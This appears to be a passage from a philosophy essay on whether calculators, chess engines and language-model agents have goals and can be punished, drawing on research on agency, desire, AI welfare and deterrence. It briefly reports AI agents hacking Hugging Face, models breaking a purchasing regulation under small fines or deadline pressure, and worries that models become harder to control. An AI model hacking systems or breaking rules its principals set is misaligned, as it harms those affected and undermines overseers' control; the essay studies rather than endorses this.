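Suppose a calculator's owner starts copying every total onto her tax return backwards, so that 421 becomes 124. A system trying to get 421 onto the return would learn to display 124, but the calculator will keep displaying 421 however long she does this.

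If all customers read numbers backwards, a calculator would still display them the usual way, but its manufacturer would start building calculators that displayed them backwards. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about thermostats. A thermostat does not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Similarly, they say that when a program learns from reward, the training process is an agent, but the program usually isn't one once training ends and its weights are fixed. An agent built on a language model might still pass this test with fixed weights, if it can read that its actions now have different effects and change its plan.

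This definition also depends on the observer's choices. MacDermott and colleagues show that whether the mouse counts as an agent depends on whether the observer labels certain variables in the causal model as "mechanisms". They also prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer. But they concede that changing a system's circumstances might distinguish its true goals from ones that only fit its behaviour so far.

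### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that an observer has to make such choices before deciding whether something is an agent: where it ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. Without these choices, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° would have the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock would have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The blog post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* gives a general recipe for inventing such goals, which is to award 1 point for whatever the system does at each moment and 0 for anything else, so that even a robot that only twitches gets the maximum score.

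These goals are as empty as the lectern's, because an observer has to know what the system will do before she can write them down. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise harder problems and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively:

- If there is no cheese in the grid, every route is equally good, and a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one that is just wandering about.
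- A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that particular piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and observers can always draw finer distinctions.
- If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become intractable.
- Goals may not show up inside the system either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

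The missing cheese is a reason to test the mouse in more than one grid. The classifiers may have failed only because raw weights are a bad place to look. The second problem is more serious and matters for punishment. Taking away the cheese doesn't penalize a mouse that only wants to stop being hungry and has plenty of bread. An experimenter could offer the mouse bread and see whether it still goes for the cheese. She could never rule out every alternative goal this way, but she only needs to rule out those that would affect the penalty.

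Dennett had already replied to the general worry in 1981. He argued that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. He imagined Martians who could predict everything humans do from physics alone. They could foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he dials to order 500 shares, but they might not notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Similarly, someone who predicts an engine's moves by running its code may not notice that engines with quite different code would also capture an undefended queen. Sometimes two sets of beliefs and desires predict a system's behaviour equally well, and Dennett thinks this is also an objective fact about the system.

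Among more recent replies, *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that ascribing goals involves interpretation, but argues that formal measures make the interpretation explicit by stating which candidate goals they consider. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) rejects frame-dependence, arguing that it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. It proposes that agency requires the highest of three classes of information processing, though meeting this condition would not prove that a system has goals.

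In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful tools if researchers are open about their assumptions. Readers can check a claim that the engine has a goal only if they know what the goal was compared with. For example, they can check the claim that a goal beats a model of the legal moves by 10⁴⁰ to 1.

### Tests that look inside

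A system may have a goal but lack the ability to reach it, just as a bad chess player may want to win as much as a good one. Partly for this reason, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both an agent's behaviour and its internal workings in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square. It made more mistakes when the grid was larger or had more walls. But rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a habit such as moving right.

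When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, although it was now useless, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Assuming that the model's goal is to reach the goal square therefore predicts most but not all of its behaviour. The researchers also trained probes, small networks that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and plans several moves long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with the map.

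In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) drew on American case law and philosophy to design a test that scores AI systems on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the lowest level for purpose is for systems that only react and have no representation of a goal. A calculator clearly belongs there. AlphaGo's move-suggesting network might too, if it only reacts to the current position. Orseau and colleagues nevertheless think that "it wants to win" is a far simpler description of the network than its weights are.

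## Whether a chess engine wants to win

A chess engine clearly pursues checkmate. If its opponent blocks one attack, it finds another, and it will sacrifice its queen if that leads to mate. Yet it seems odd to say that it minds losing. This matters for punishment, because if the engine doesn't want to win, a lost game or a deducted point can hardly be unwelcome to it.

### Who beat Kasparov

In February 1996, IBM's computer Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, who went on to win the match. Later that month, in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) argued that Deep Blue, not its principal designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, had won the first game. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue calculated that it had time to capture a stray pawn, a move that Hsu and the grandmasters watching would never have dared to consider. Dennett compared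 Hsu to Kasparov's teachers, who also deserved congratulations but were not the ones who beat Deep Blue in the match.

Deep Blue can be credited with the pawn capture because it compared the capture with other moves and selected it for where it led. It can't be enough that Hsu would not have found the moves himself. Few people could multiply 7,919 by 6,841 in a second, but that doesn't make the answer their calculator's achievement. Dennett counts Deep Blue as an intentional system because attributing beliefs and purposes to it explains moves like the pawn capture.

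He was more willing to give Deep Blue credit than blame. Cheating is "literally unthinkable" to a chess computer, and he saw nothing else that an agent that can only play chess could be blamed for. An engine can still break a rule that its program doesn't represent, like the engines in the second section that repeated a position too early, but that is hardly a guilty choice. Deep Blue is innocent because it can do so little, so its innocence is not evidence about whether it wants anything.

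In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List thinks that calling a chess computer an agent that makes choices over-interprets it. He points out that one can also describe it as a deterministic system with a rule that takes each board position to the next. This description mentions no goals or options, and he thinks it explains the computer's behaviour equally well. But the rule is to play whichever move scores highest, and List concedes in a footnote that a rule stated this way may not have eliminated choice. The alternative is a table listing a move for each of the more than 10⁴⁰ positions in chess. List also defines a desire as a representation of a target state or a ranking of possible states, and an evaluation function ranks states.

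### A two-move search

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon described the basic design of a classical engine before anyone had built one. He proposed an evaluation function that is mostly the total value of a player's pieces minus the opponent's total, with a queen worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king is worth 200, so checkmate outweighs everything else.

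Suppose the two sides have equal pieces, and an engine looks two moves ahead, at its own move and the opponent's reply. It is choosing between three captures:

- **Queen takes pawn.** If the opponent takes the queen, the score is 1 − 9 = −8. If the opponent makes a quiet move instead, it is +1.
- **Bishop takes knight.** If the opponent takes the bishop, the score is 3 − 3 = 0. After a quiet move it is +3.
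- **Rook takes bishop.** The opponent can't take anything in return, so the score is +3.

Scored by their worst cases, the three captures are worth −8, 0 and +3, so the engine takes the bishop with its rook.

Now a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the evaluation function and changes nothing else. The queen capture leads to +8 or −1, the bishop capture to 0 or −3, and the rook capture to −3. The worst cases are −1, −3 and −3, so the engine offers its queen for a pawn. This move scores only −1 because the search now chooses replies for an opponent who is also playing to lose and would refuse the queen. An ordinary opponent would take it, which raises the score to +8.

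People have built chess engines designed to lose. In a computer chess forum thread, *A Stockfish that tries to lose every game of chess*, one user recalls that the developer of the Andscacs engine once inverted its evaluation and named the result Andworst. The user says they could not even draw against it, because it always lost. The chess site Lichess hosts a bot called WorstFish, which uses Stockfish to evaluate every legal move and then plays the worst one. In one game it opened with two pawn moves that allowed immediate checkmate, which the opponent missed but still went on to win.

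### Whose goal it was

Losing is WorstFish's own goal, even though its programmer gave it that goal by typing a minus sign. Its moves are organised around losing the game it is playing, whatever its opponent does. The programmer presumably wanted to amuse people with an opponent that is very hard to lose to, and he may never hear about a particular game, let alone care who wins it.

The exact goal of an ordinary engine is harder to state. Suppose the opponent is about to take the engine's trapped queen, but the engine can first give check with a pawn that the opponent must capture. Because the engine looks only two moves ahead, it scores this option as −1, compared with −9 for losing the queen at once. It gives up the pawn, loses the queen a move later anyway, and ends up at −10. Programmers call this the horizon effect, and they reduce it by making engines search further when a position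 is unsettled.

One could describe the engine as wanting only a high score at the end of its search, or as wanting to win but being short-sighted and treating the score as an estimate of its chances. Nothing in the program determines which description is right, because the same number functions as both a belief and a desire. Belief and desire are easier to separate in an engine like AlphaZero. Its network estimates who will win, which resembles a belief, and its search favours moves with better estimates, which is more like a desire.

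### Looking ahead inside a network

Some neural networks can play chess well without search, so there is no tree of moves to inspect. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied one such network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong neural engine. The network takes a position as input and assigns a probability to each legal move. The researchers wanted to know whether it looks ahead to future moves or relies only on rules of thumb.

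They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Three lines of evidence suggested that the network already represents the later move, here the rook move, when it chooses the first one:

- The network has separate internal activity for each square of the board. The researchers replaced the activity for the later move's destination, such as h4, with activity from a slightly altered position. In one of the middle layers, the average effect was enough to cut a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13%. Even the most influential of the unrelated squares had an average effect that would only have cut it to 37%.
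- One component often passes information from the later move's destination back to the first move's destination. The researchers cut this single connection, out of about 1.5 million. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less.
- A simple probe of the network's activity identified the later move's destination with 92% accuracy. Similar probes managed only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

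Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead, so the network may not look ahead in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead (four moves by one side and three replies), though the evidence for the seventh was faint. He also examined puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good. Disrupting the network's activity for a later move in one line often made it more likely to choose the other line. This is some evidence that the network compares options, which McCarthy required for having options. But Cruz could not tell whether he had found true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

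Even true planning would not show that the network wants to win. WorstFish looks ahead using the same engine as Stockfish, but does so to lose. It would be better evidence if the network reliably chose a win once it had found one, but sometimes it doesn't. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collects 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the network's top choice at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. The correct move usually involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. Yet in 97% of cases, the network rated its winning chances higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. When the researchers weakened its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

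A newer Leela network had similar trouble with a checkmate in one move. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* that it gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced this partly to the network overestimating a defensive problem around one of its own pawns.

People also see a winning sacrifice and are too afraid to play it, so these failures don't prove that the networks lack the goal of winning. But they do mean that assuming a network wants to win predicts its choices less well than its playing strength would suggest. The full engine does better because, with enough search, it finds the solutions that the network rejected. A question about whether Leela wants to win should therefore specify either the network or the whole engine, which is what normally enters tournaments.

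### Four theories of desire

Whether an engine wants anything also depends on what a desire is. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) apply four theories of desire to a self-driving taxi. They treat Dennett's view separately because they think many AI systems obviously have desires on that view. The table applies the four theories to a classical engine, an engine like AlphaZero during training, and the same engine after release, when its weights no longer change.

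| Theory | What wanting to win consists of | Classical engine | Engine in training | Released engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | A tendency to do whatever one believes will lead to a win | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proper function | An internal state whose function is to cause that behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward learning | A learning system that treats winning as a reward | No | Yes | No |
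| Feeling | A disposition to feel pleasure at winning | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

Under the disposition theory, a chess engine wants to win only if the results of its search count as beliefs. Someone might object that real beliefs must be able to influence what their owner says. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this requirement would deny desires to infants and most animals, and that any account broad enough to include them would also include the taxi. This reply is weaker for a chess engine, because it receives only moves and a clock time, while a taxi has to detect streets, passengers and pedestrians. A theory could reasonably require beliefs to draw on more information about the world than a chess engine receives.

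According to the proper function theory, what an engine wants depends on what its states are for, and designers can give a state its function just as evolution or learning can. This theory usually agrees with the disposition theory, but not always. Suppose a programmer types the minus sign by mistake and releases the engine without noticing. The disposition theory implies that the engine wants to lose, while the proper function theory implies that it wants to win but has a defect that makes it play badly. If an arbiter tried to penalise this engine by declaring its games lost, the engine would be getting what it wants according to the disposition theory, but not according to the proper function theory.

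The reward theory identifies desires with the workings of a learning system. Altehenger and colleagues give the example of Louis, who is dancing with Ella. When he makes the right step, she smiles, and seeing her smile strengthens whatever in him produced the step. On this theory, that strengthening is what Louis's desire for people to smile at him consists of. Nothing similar happens in a classical engine, because its formula stays the same whether it wins or loses. AlphaZero meets the theory's condition for having desires during training, although less directly than Louis does. The results of its games train its estimates, the estimates guide its search, and the network learns to copy the moves that the search selects.

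Jenner and colleagues report that the Leela network they studied learned from an earlier model's searches, not from its own games. Its training rewarded it for matching those searches and for predicting game results, including losses. On the reward theory, it is hard to see how the network ever wanted to win, even though it plays much as if it did.

The theory also implies that an engine stops wanting to win when its training ends, even if it keeps playing the same moves. This is hard to accept, because a person who lost the ability to learn from rewards could presumably still want a cup of coffee. A defender could reply that the person's learning system is damaged but still there. That reply wouldn't apply to a released engine, because the training program is separate software that most users never receive.

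On the feeling theory, Altehenger and colleagues leave the question open for AI systems, because nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on. This is a reason for uncertainty, but it doesn't suggest that a chess engine enjoys winning. A classical engine uses scores to choose moves, and there is no sign that a high score produces anything like pleasure.

These theories also help explain why it sounds wrong to say that an engine cares about winning. On the account that Altehenger and colleagues adopt, to care about something is just to want it for its own sake, so an engine that wants to win for no further reason would care about winning. Other philosophers think that caring is a disposition to have certain emotions. On their account, someone who cares about a game is likely to be upset about losing it, and an engine can pursue a win without caring about it.

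### Goals and values

Human players often care about more than winning. *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes an adult playing chess with a child. The adult could win almost every game, but she is patient and tries to understand how the child sees the position. She sometimes chooses moves that make the game more interesting, whereas a standard engine plays the child exactly as it would play Kasparov.

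The adult has values, which are things that matter to her for their own sake and by which she can rank her goals. She can decide that winning this game matters less than the child's enjoyment. The engine also makes trade-offs, such as giving up a pawn to protect its king, but only between features of a position that help it win, and it cannot weigh winning itself against anything else.

Dennett imagines a grandmaster who deliberately loses a game to save a life or keep a promise. People might well blame a human player who refused to do this. An engine that plays on in the same situation has no representation of the promise, so it has not decided that winning matters more.

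A programmer could try to give the engine something to pursue besides winning by subtracting 2 points for any move that beats a child in fewer than 20 moves. The engine would then sometimes delay a win. The programmer would have chosen how much a longer game is worth, but people did not choose their starting values either. More importantly, a person, unlike the engine, can notice that she has become too keen on winning and try to change.

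As far as Dennett knew, Deep Blue could not notice or criticise the basic parameters that governed its search and evaluation. To do that, it would need beliefs about its own beliefs, desires about its own desires, and far richer information about the world outside the chessboard. He thought that adding all this would take far more work than the original programming and would turn Deep Blue into a radically different sort of agent.

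## Why a calculator and a system with goals fail to be punished for different reasons

The woman who smashed her calculator could have chosen a different penalty, such as taking out the battery, shutting the calculator in a drawer for a month or making it divide 1 by 7 all night. None of these would have been worse for it than the others, because a calculator has no goals that she could obstruct.

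Suppose an arbiter penalises Stockfish for breaking a tournament rule. Deducting half a point from its tournament score would not affect its goal, because the engine plays to win the game on the board and has no representation of the tournament table. Making it start its next game without a queen would make winning much harder. The same penalty would help WorstFish, a bot that plays to lose, so the arbiter would have to remove its opponent's queen instead. Philosophy Talk's *Digital Persons?* says that punishing robots that have desires would mean taking away things they want. An arbiter can choose a penalty that hinders an engine's goal or one that doesn't, but a calculator has no goal to hinder.

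Punishing a calculator fails because it has no goals for a punishment to work against. A chess engine has goals, so if punishing it fails, the reason is that some other condition of punishment is not or cannot be met. We can call the first failure futility and the second impossibility, though the labels are slightly arbitrary, since it is also impossible to punish a calculator.

### What would have to change

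Futile punishment and impossible punishment differ in what would have to change for the punishment to succeed. A harsher penalty, a better law or a fairer hearing would not make it possible to punish a calculator. The calculator would have to become another kind of thing. An engineer could build it into a robot that wants to file correct tax returns, but a court would then be punishing the robot, and the calculator would be only one of its parts.

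A system with goals already has something for a penalty to work against. What it lacks varies from case to case:

| What is missing | Example | What might supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable penalty | An engine loses tournament points that it does not represent | A penalty that affects its goal |
| Memory | An agent has no record of its offence | Saved notes |
| Identity over time | Developers deleted the copy that offended and now run another | Keeping the same copy running |
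| Understanding | An engine has no representation of the rule it broke | Information about the rule, and the ability to use it |
| Capacity to suffer | A robot pursues goals but feels nothing | Nobody knows |

People can remove the first two obstacles fairly easily, though choosing a penalty takes some care. Shutdown, which many people assume is the worst thing that can happen to a machine, is a setback only if it stops the machine from getting what it aims at. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), recounts that when AI agents hacked Hugging Face, one agent was told to proceed only if it accepted what the agents called "permadeath". An agent that cares only about the group's success may accept its own shutdown to achieve it.

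Once the offending copy is gone, it is harder to ensure that the system being punished is the one that committed the offense. A law could hold every copy liable for what any of them did, but it could not make a copy that did nothing the offender.

Whether a lack of understanding can be fixed depends on the system. An agent built on a language model can at least read a rule and take it into account. A chess engine would need beliefs about much more than chess, and if Dennett is right about Deep Blue, it might, like the calculator, have to become another kind of thing before anyone could justly punish it. But it would keep the goal that makes losing a queen a setback, and a calculator has no such goal.

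It may be impossible to add the capacity to suffer to a machine. Suleyman thinks consciousness is very likely biological, in which case programming could not produce it. Others think the right functional organisation would be enough to produce it. This disagreement matters only if punishment requires suffering.

### Whether a punished machine must suffer

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. He thinks someone must be answerable for the deaths, but that it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer for a decision they did not control, which leaves only the machine to blame.

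Sparrow holds that something can be guilty only if people can at least imagine punishing it. A fugitive whom the police never catch is still guilty, because punishing him would be appropriate. For a machine, Sparrow considers docking wages it had earned, restraining it, sending electric shocks through the electrodes it uses to sense damage, and destroying it. He accepts that such treatment could frustrate the machine's desires, but denies that it would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. They would have to be able to pity it, and to feel that they owed it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that "suffered" because it could not log on to play chess in its spare time would not meet this standard, and Sparrow believes that no machine ever will.

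If Sparrow is right, nobody can punish a calculator or a chess engine, and both fail to meet the same requirement for punishment. But the calculator also lacks desires to frustrate. Sparrow places children and perhaps future machines between things with little or no autonomy and full moral agents. His argument therefore still allows a distinction between futile and impossible punishment, but the distinction matters less in practice because choosing a better penalty would not be enough to punish the engine.

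It is doubtful that punishment requires suffering, though. Sparrow says in a note that retribution seems to require it, that deterrence also suggests it, and that rehabilitation may or may not require it. The argument from deterrence is weak, because a threat can deter anything that counts the penalty against committing the offence, whether or not the penalty would hurt.

Retribution is more difficult. Suppose an android causes a man to lose his left eye, and a court has the android's left eye removed. The android feels no pain and isn't bothered, so the man may well think retribution has not been achieved. But people sometimes accept retribution that causes the offender no suffering. If Ann destroys Ben's tablet and a court destroys hers in return, they may be even, although Ann never used hers and doesn't care about losing it.

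Ann's case is less convincing than it seems. Losing a tablet normally matters to people, and if it makes no difference to Ann, she resembles Thomsen's meat-eater, whose sentence was two weeks of food she enjoyed. And if matching the damage were enough, smashing a calculator that had ruined a tax return would also be retribution. A better example is Thomsen's offender whom the state sedates and kills in her sleep. She feels nothing, but she loses the chance to do everything she wanted. Likewise, the court has set the android back if it needs two eyes to judge distances in its work, but not if the eye it loses is a spare.

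*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (The Gradient, 2023) answers Sparrow differently. It concedes that punishment may require harming its target, and uses "punishment*" for doing the same things to a robot that cannot be seriously harmed, such as destroying it in a way that expresses condemnation. Its hypothetical robots feel no pain but have "machine guilt", a state that registers that an act was wrong and how serious it was, and makes the robot revise its judgement of similar acts. Humans may need the pain of guilt to learn this lesson. The paper argues that it is better if robots can learn it without pain, and that anyone who still wants them to hurt should question their reasons for punishing people.

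That is a good reply to the claim that punishing machines is useful only if they suffer. But it comes with the concession that engineers could design robots that revise their judgements as soon as someone tells them they did wrong. The unwelcome part of punishment* would then serve no purpose, leaving only correction. The argument also assumes that robots that feel no pain and are autonomous in only one domain have little or no moral status, even though people can frustrate their desires.

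### Whether things can go badly for a system that feels nothing

*AI Wellbeing*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, considers three theories of what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists think it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think it is having certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. Like a car, a calculator can be in good or bad working order, but it has no stake in what happens to it under any of these theories, because it feels nothing, wants nothing and knows nothing.

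A system with desires might have a stake under the second theory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents built on a language model that live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent plans its day using a written description of its goals and a running record of what it has observed. One had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, so it invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. Suppose the town's authorities cancelled the party because the agent had broken a rule. If the agent really wanted the party, and getting what one wants is good in itself, the penalty would be bad for the agent even if it felt no disappointment.

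Many philosophers reply that nothing can be good or bad for something that isn't conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer several arguments against this requirement, including these two:

- People's lives can improve while they are unconscious. Someone whose wishes come true during a dreamless sleep might naturally say on waking that life had got better overnight.
- Imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. Now give it one unchanging experience, a plain white visual field. It is hard to believe that this would suddenly make the satisfaction of its desires good for it, so consciousness does not seem to be the missing ingredient.

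In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit replies that a white field is the wrong kind of experience. He thinks a being must have the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences before anything can benefit it. The sleeper already has this capacity. Veit also thinks we would readily accept that an AI was better off if it felt satisfaction when it got what it wanted. An orchid can be healthy or sick, and someone may love it, but Veit denies that it has any welfare, because there is no subject for its health or anyone's love to benefit.

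The orchid example proves little, because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini agree that plants lack welfare and can say that plants lack desires. Veit's argument about unconscious desires is stronger. If he discovered that he had unknowingly been working towards something he felt no attraction to, he would not think that achieving it made him better off.

Desire theorists have a similar worry about compulsions. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he saw that was off. Hiding the radios would frustrate this disposition, but it is hard to see how it would harm him. Many desire theorists therefore count only genuine desires toward welfare. As *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* points out, if genuine desires must be connected to experience, AI systems without consciousness might have no welfare.

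Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a desire could instead be genuine because it comes from reasoning about how to achieve one's basic goals, not from habit or compulsion. But this does not explain what makes the basic goals genuine. Someone in Quinn's state could reason carefully about how to reach a radio on a high shelf. A chess engine reasons about how to win, but its pursuit of winning might still be more like that person's compulsion than like an ordinary person's wish to win.

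Frustrating a system's goal is enough to harm it only on some versions of the desire theory. If the system must also have feelings, losing a queen sets back a chess engine's goal without being bad for the engine. Someone judging whether an engine or an AI agent can be punished should therefore say which view they are relying on. They don't need to choose for a calculator, because it has no goals to frustrate.

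### The harm in a punishment that fails

Suppose the woman learns that she mistyped a figure and the calculator was working perfectly. She has lost a calculator for nothing. If it belonged to her neighbour, she owes her neighbour a new one, but she owes the calculator nothing. Sparrow uses a similar discovery to test whether a machine can be punished. If it can, people who learn that another aircraft dropped the bomb should feel that they have seriously wronged the machine they punished.

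How bad a failed punishment is depends on which condition is missing. If the target has no stake in what happens to it, the punishment does it no harm. If it has a stake but doesn't understand what it did, it suffers the full harm without the justification. Sparrow says child soldiers are not appropriate objects of punishment because they can't understand the connection between the punishment and their crime, yet locking them up would still be terrible for them. An AI agent with a stake but no memory of its offence would be in a similar position. Punishing a system with goals can therefore be worse than punishing a calculator, because the system can meet more of the conditions for punishment, including the one that makes harm possible.

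Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing is good or bad for it. If so, overriding an autonomous system's decisions might wrong it even though no penalty could harm it. A calculator makes no decisions, so it could not be wronged in this way.

Nobody knows which AI systems, if any, can be harmed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare this to watching a video of someone in a room. Pressing a button wins you ten dollars and tortures the person, but there is a 90% chance that the "person" is a robotic dummy. They think pressing the button would be wrong, and that it is reasonable to give at least a 10% chance that some existing AI systems can be harmed. The comparison is persuasive for harm that achieves almost nothing, but much less so for shutting down a dangerous agent, where the benefit may be far greater than ten dollars.

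Anthropic has adopted a rule for the first kind of case. Since 12 November 2026, it has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the ban does not cover ordinary frustration, dark creative themes, or testing and research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain about its models' moral status, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026), and will enforce the ban mainly by ending conversations.

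Suleyman objects that AIs do not suffer and have no innate preferences, and that training them to think they might be conscious will make them much harder to control. This danger would exist even if AIs did suffer, but it comes from what developers teach models about themselves, and a company could forbid cruelty without teaching its models that they can suffer. He is right that a model's statements about its own moral status are poor evidence if its developers trained it on documents that discuss the subject. A judge should therefore give little weight to such a model's claim that a penalty hurts.

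### Machines that barely have goals

The distinction between futility and impossibility seems to need a line between systems that have goals and systems that don't. A commenter in the online discussion *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI* describes a short program that one could interpret as an agent that wants only to print as many prime numbers as possible. The commenter sees nothing bad about shutting it off or making it print other numbers. If the program has a goal, punishing it is impossible rather than futile, which seems to credit a few lines of code with far too much.

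The program as described probably has no goal, because "it prints the next prime" is enough to predict its output. But a programmer could let it check each page and reprint any smudged numbers, then switch to another printer when one jams, and then find ways to buy more paper. By the end it would have a goal, though no single addition obviously gave it one.

A thermostat is somewhere between a calculator and a system with goals. Opening a window on a cold day works against it, in a sense, but its only response is to turn on the heating, which does nothing about the window. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini place biological and artificial systems on a spectrum of behavioural complexity, with microbes and simple sensors near one end and adult humans at the other. They think language agents come very close to the human end and self-driving cars are much further from it.

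There is probably no sharp boundary between futile and impossible punishment, and an engineer could turn a calculator into an agent through a long series of small changes. The two failures still have different causes. Hearing also comes in degrees, but shouting an order at a stone fails for a different reason from shouting it at someone who doesn't speak the language, and a translator would help only the person. For a thermostat, it hardly matters whether we call punishment futile or impossible, because the only thing that might count as its goal is a temperature, and it can't learn that there was a rule or that it broke one.

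## Whether a penalty can reach a system and change what it does

A driver may keep to the speed limit because she saw a sign warning of cameras, or because she paid a fine last month. The sign works by deterrence, since the prospect of a penalty changes her choice. The fine works by learning, since the experience of a penalty changes what she does later. A machine can be capable of responding in only one of these ways. It can also be incapable of both, even if it has a goal that a penalty obstructs. Making Stockfish start its next game without a queen hinders it, but doesn't make it less likely to repeat whatever it was penalized for.

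### The price of an offence

The economist Gary Becker gave deterrence its standard form in 1968. As Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, summarise it, a rational agent complies when the expected penalty is greater than the expected benefit of breaking the rule:

*p* × *c* > *g*,

where *p* is the probability of the penalty, *c* is what it would cost the agent, and *g* is what the agent would gain from the offence.

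Suppose a software agent resells concert tickets and considers only money. It can make £500 by breaking a resale rule, and the fine is £2,000. The agent follows the rule if the regulator catches 30% of offenders, because the expected fine is £600, but breaks it if the regulator catches only 20%, because the expected fine falls to £400.

Suppose a tournament threatens a chess engine with a certain fine of £1 million for repeating a position before move 30, and the engine scores repeating 0.40 higher than its next best move. Its evaluation function scores only the board position, so the fine does not reduce that 0.40 advantage. A fine of £1 billion would work no better. Even the loss of a queen in the next game would not deter the engine, because its search covers only the current game and does not include an arbiter's actions. Deterrence depends on how much weight a penalty has in the agent's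 choice, which may be zero even when the penalty would be a real setback.

Subtracting 0.50 from the score of any repetition, as in the earlier tournament example, would stop the engine repeating positions whether or not the tournament kept the fine.

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) raises a similar worry about AI agents in general. Because they do not value money or personal freedom by default, it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. Cranefield and Oren (2026) are more hopeful in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, where they expect a rational software agent to put more effort into work for which someone can sanction it. That is plausible for an agent designed to take sanctions into account, as the ticket agent does with fines.

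### Threatening language models

An agent built on a language model can at least read a threat. Okamoto and colleagues tested how twelve models responded to one. Each model acted as a company's purchasing bot and had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A state regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the regulation cost the company an extra $2,400. The researchers varied the wording of the rule, the size of the fine and the likelihood of an audit.

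The small fine was $2,400 and an audit was "unlikely", so breaking the rule was profitable. The large fine was $7,200 and an audit was "likely", so obeying was more profitable as long as the chance of an audit was above one in three. When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it in 100% of trials with no fine, 34% with the small fine and 100% with the large one. Becker would predict the rise from 34% to 100%, but not the full obedience without a fine, because breaking a rule that carries no fine costs nothing. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop under the small fine to a well-known study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after a fine was introduced, apparently because they took it for a price.

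Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, obeyed the regulation every time, with or without the small fine. Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed in only 8% of trials when the prompt only mentioned the regulation and the fine was small, but in 92% when the prompt also mentioned that another company had been fined. With the same wording and fine, all twelve models obeyed in 9% of trials or fewer when an employee spoke of an urgent deadline. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but most of these differences are very large.

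The company would have paid the fine, though, not the bot. The experiment shows that a threat against an owner can change the behavior of a machine that acts to save its owner money, but not that the machine would act to avoid a penalty to itself.

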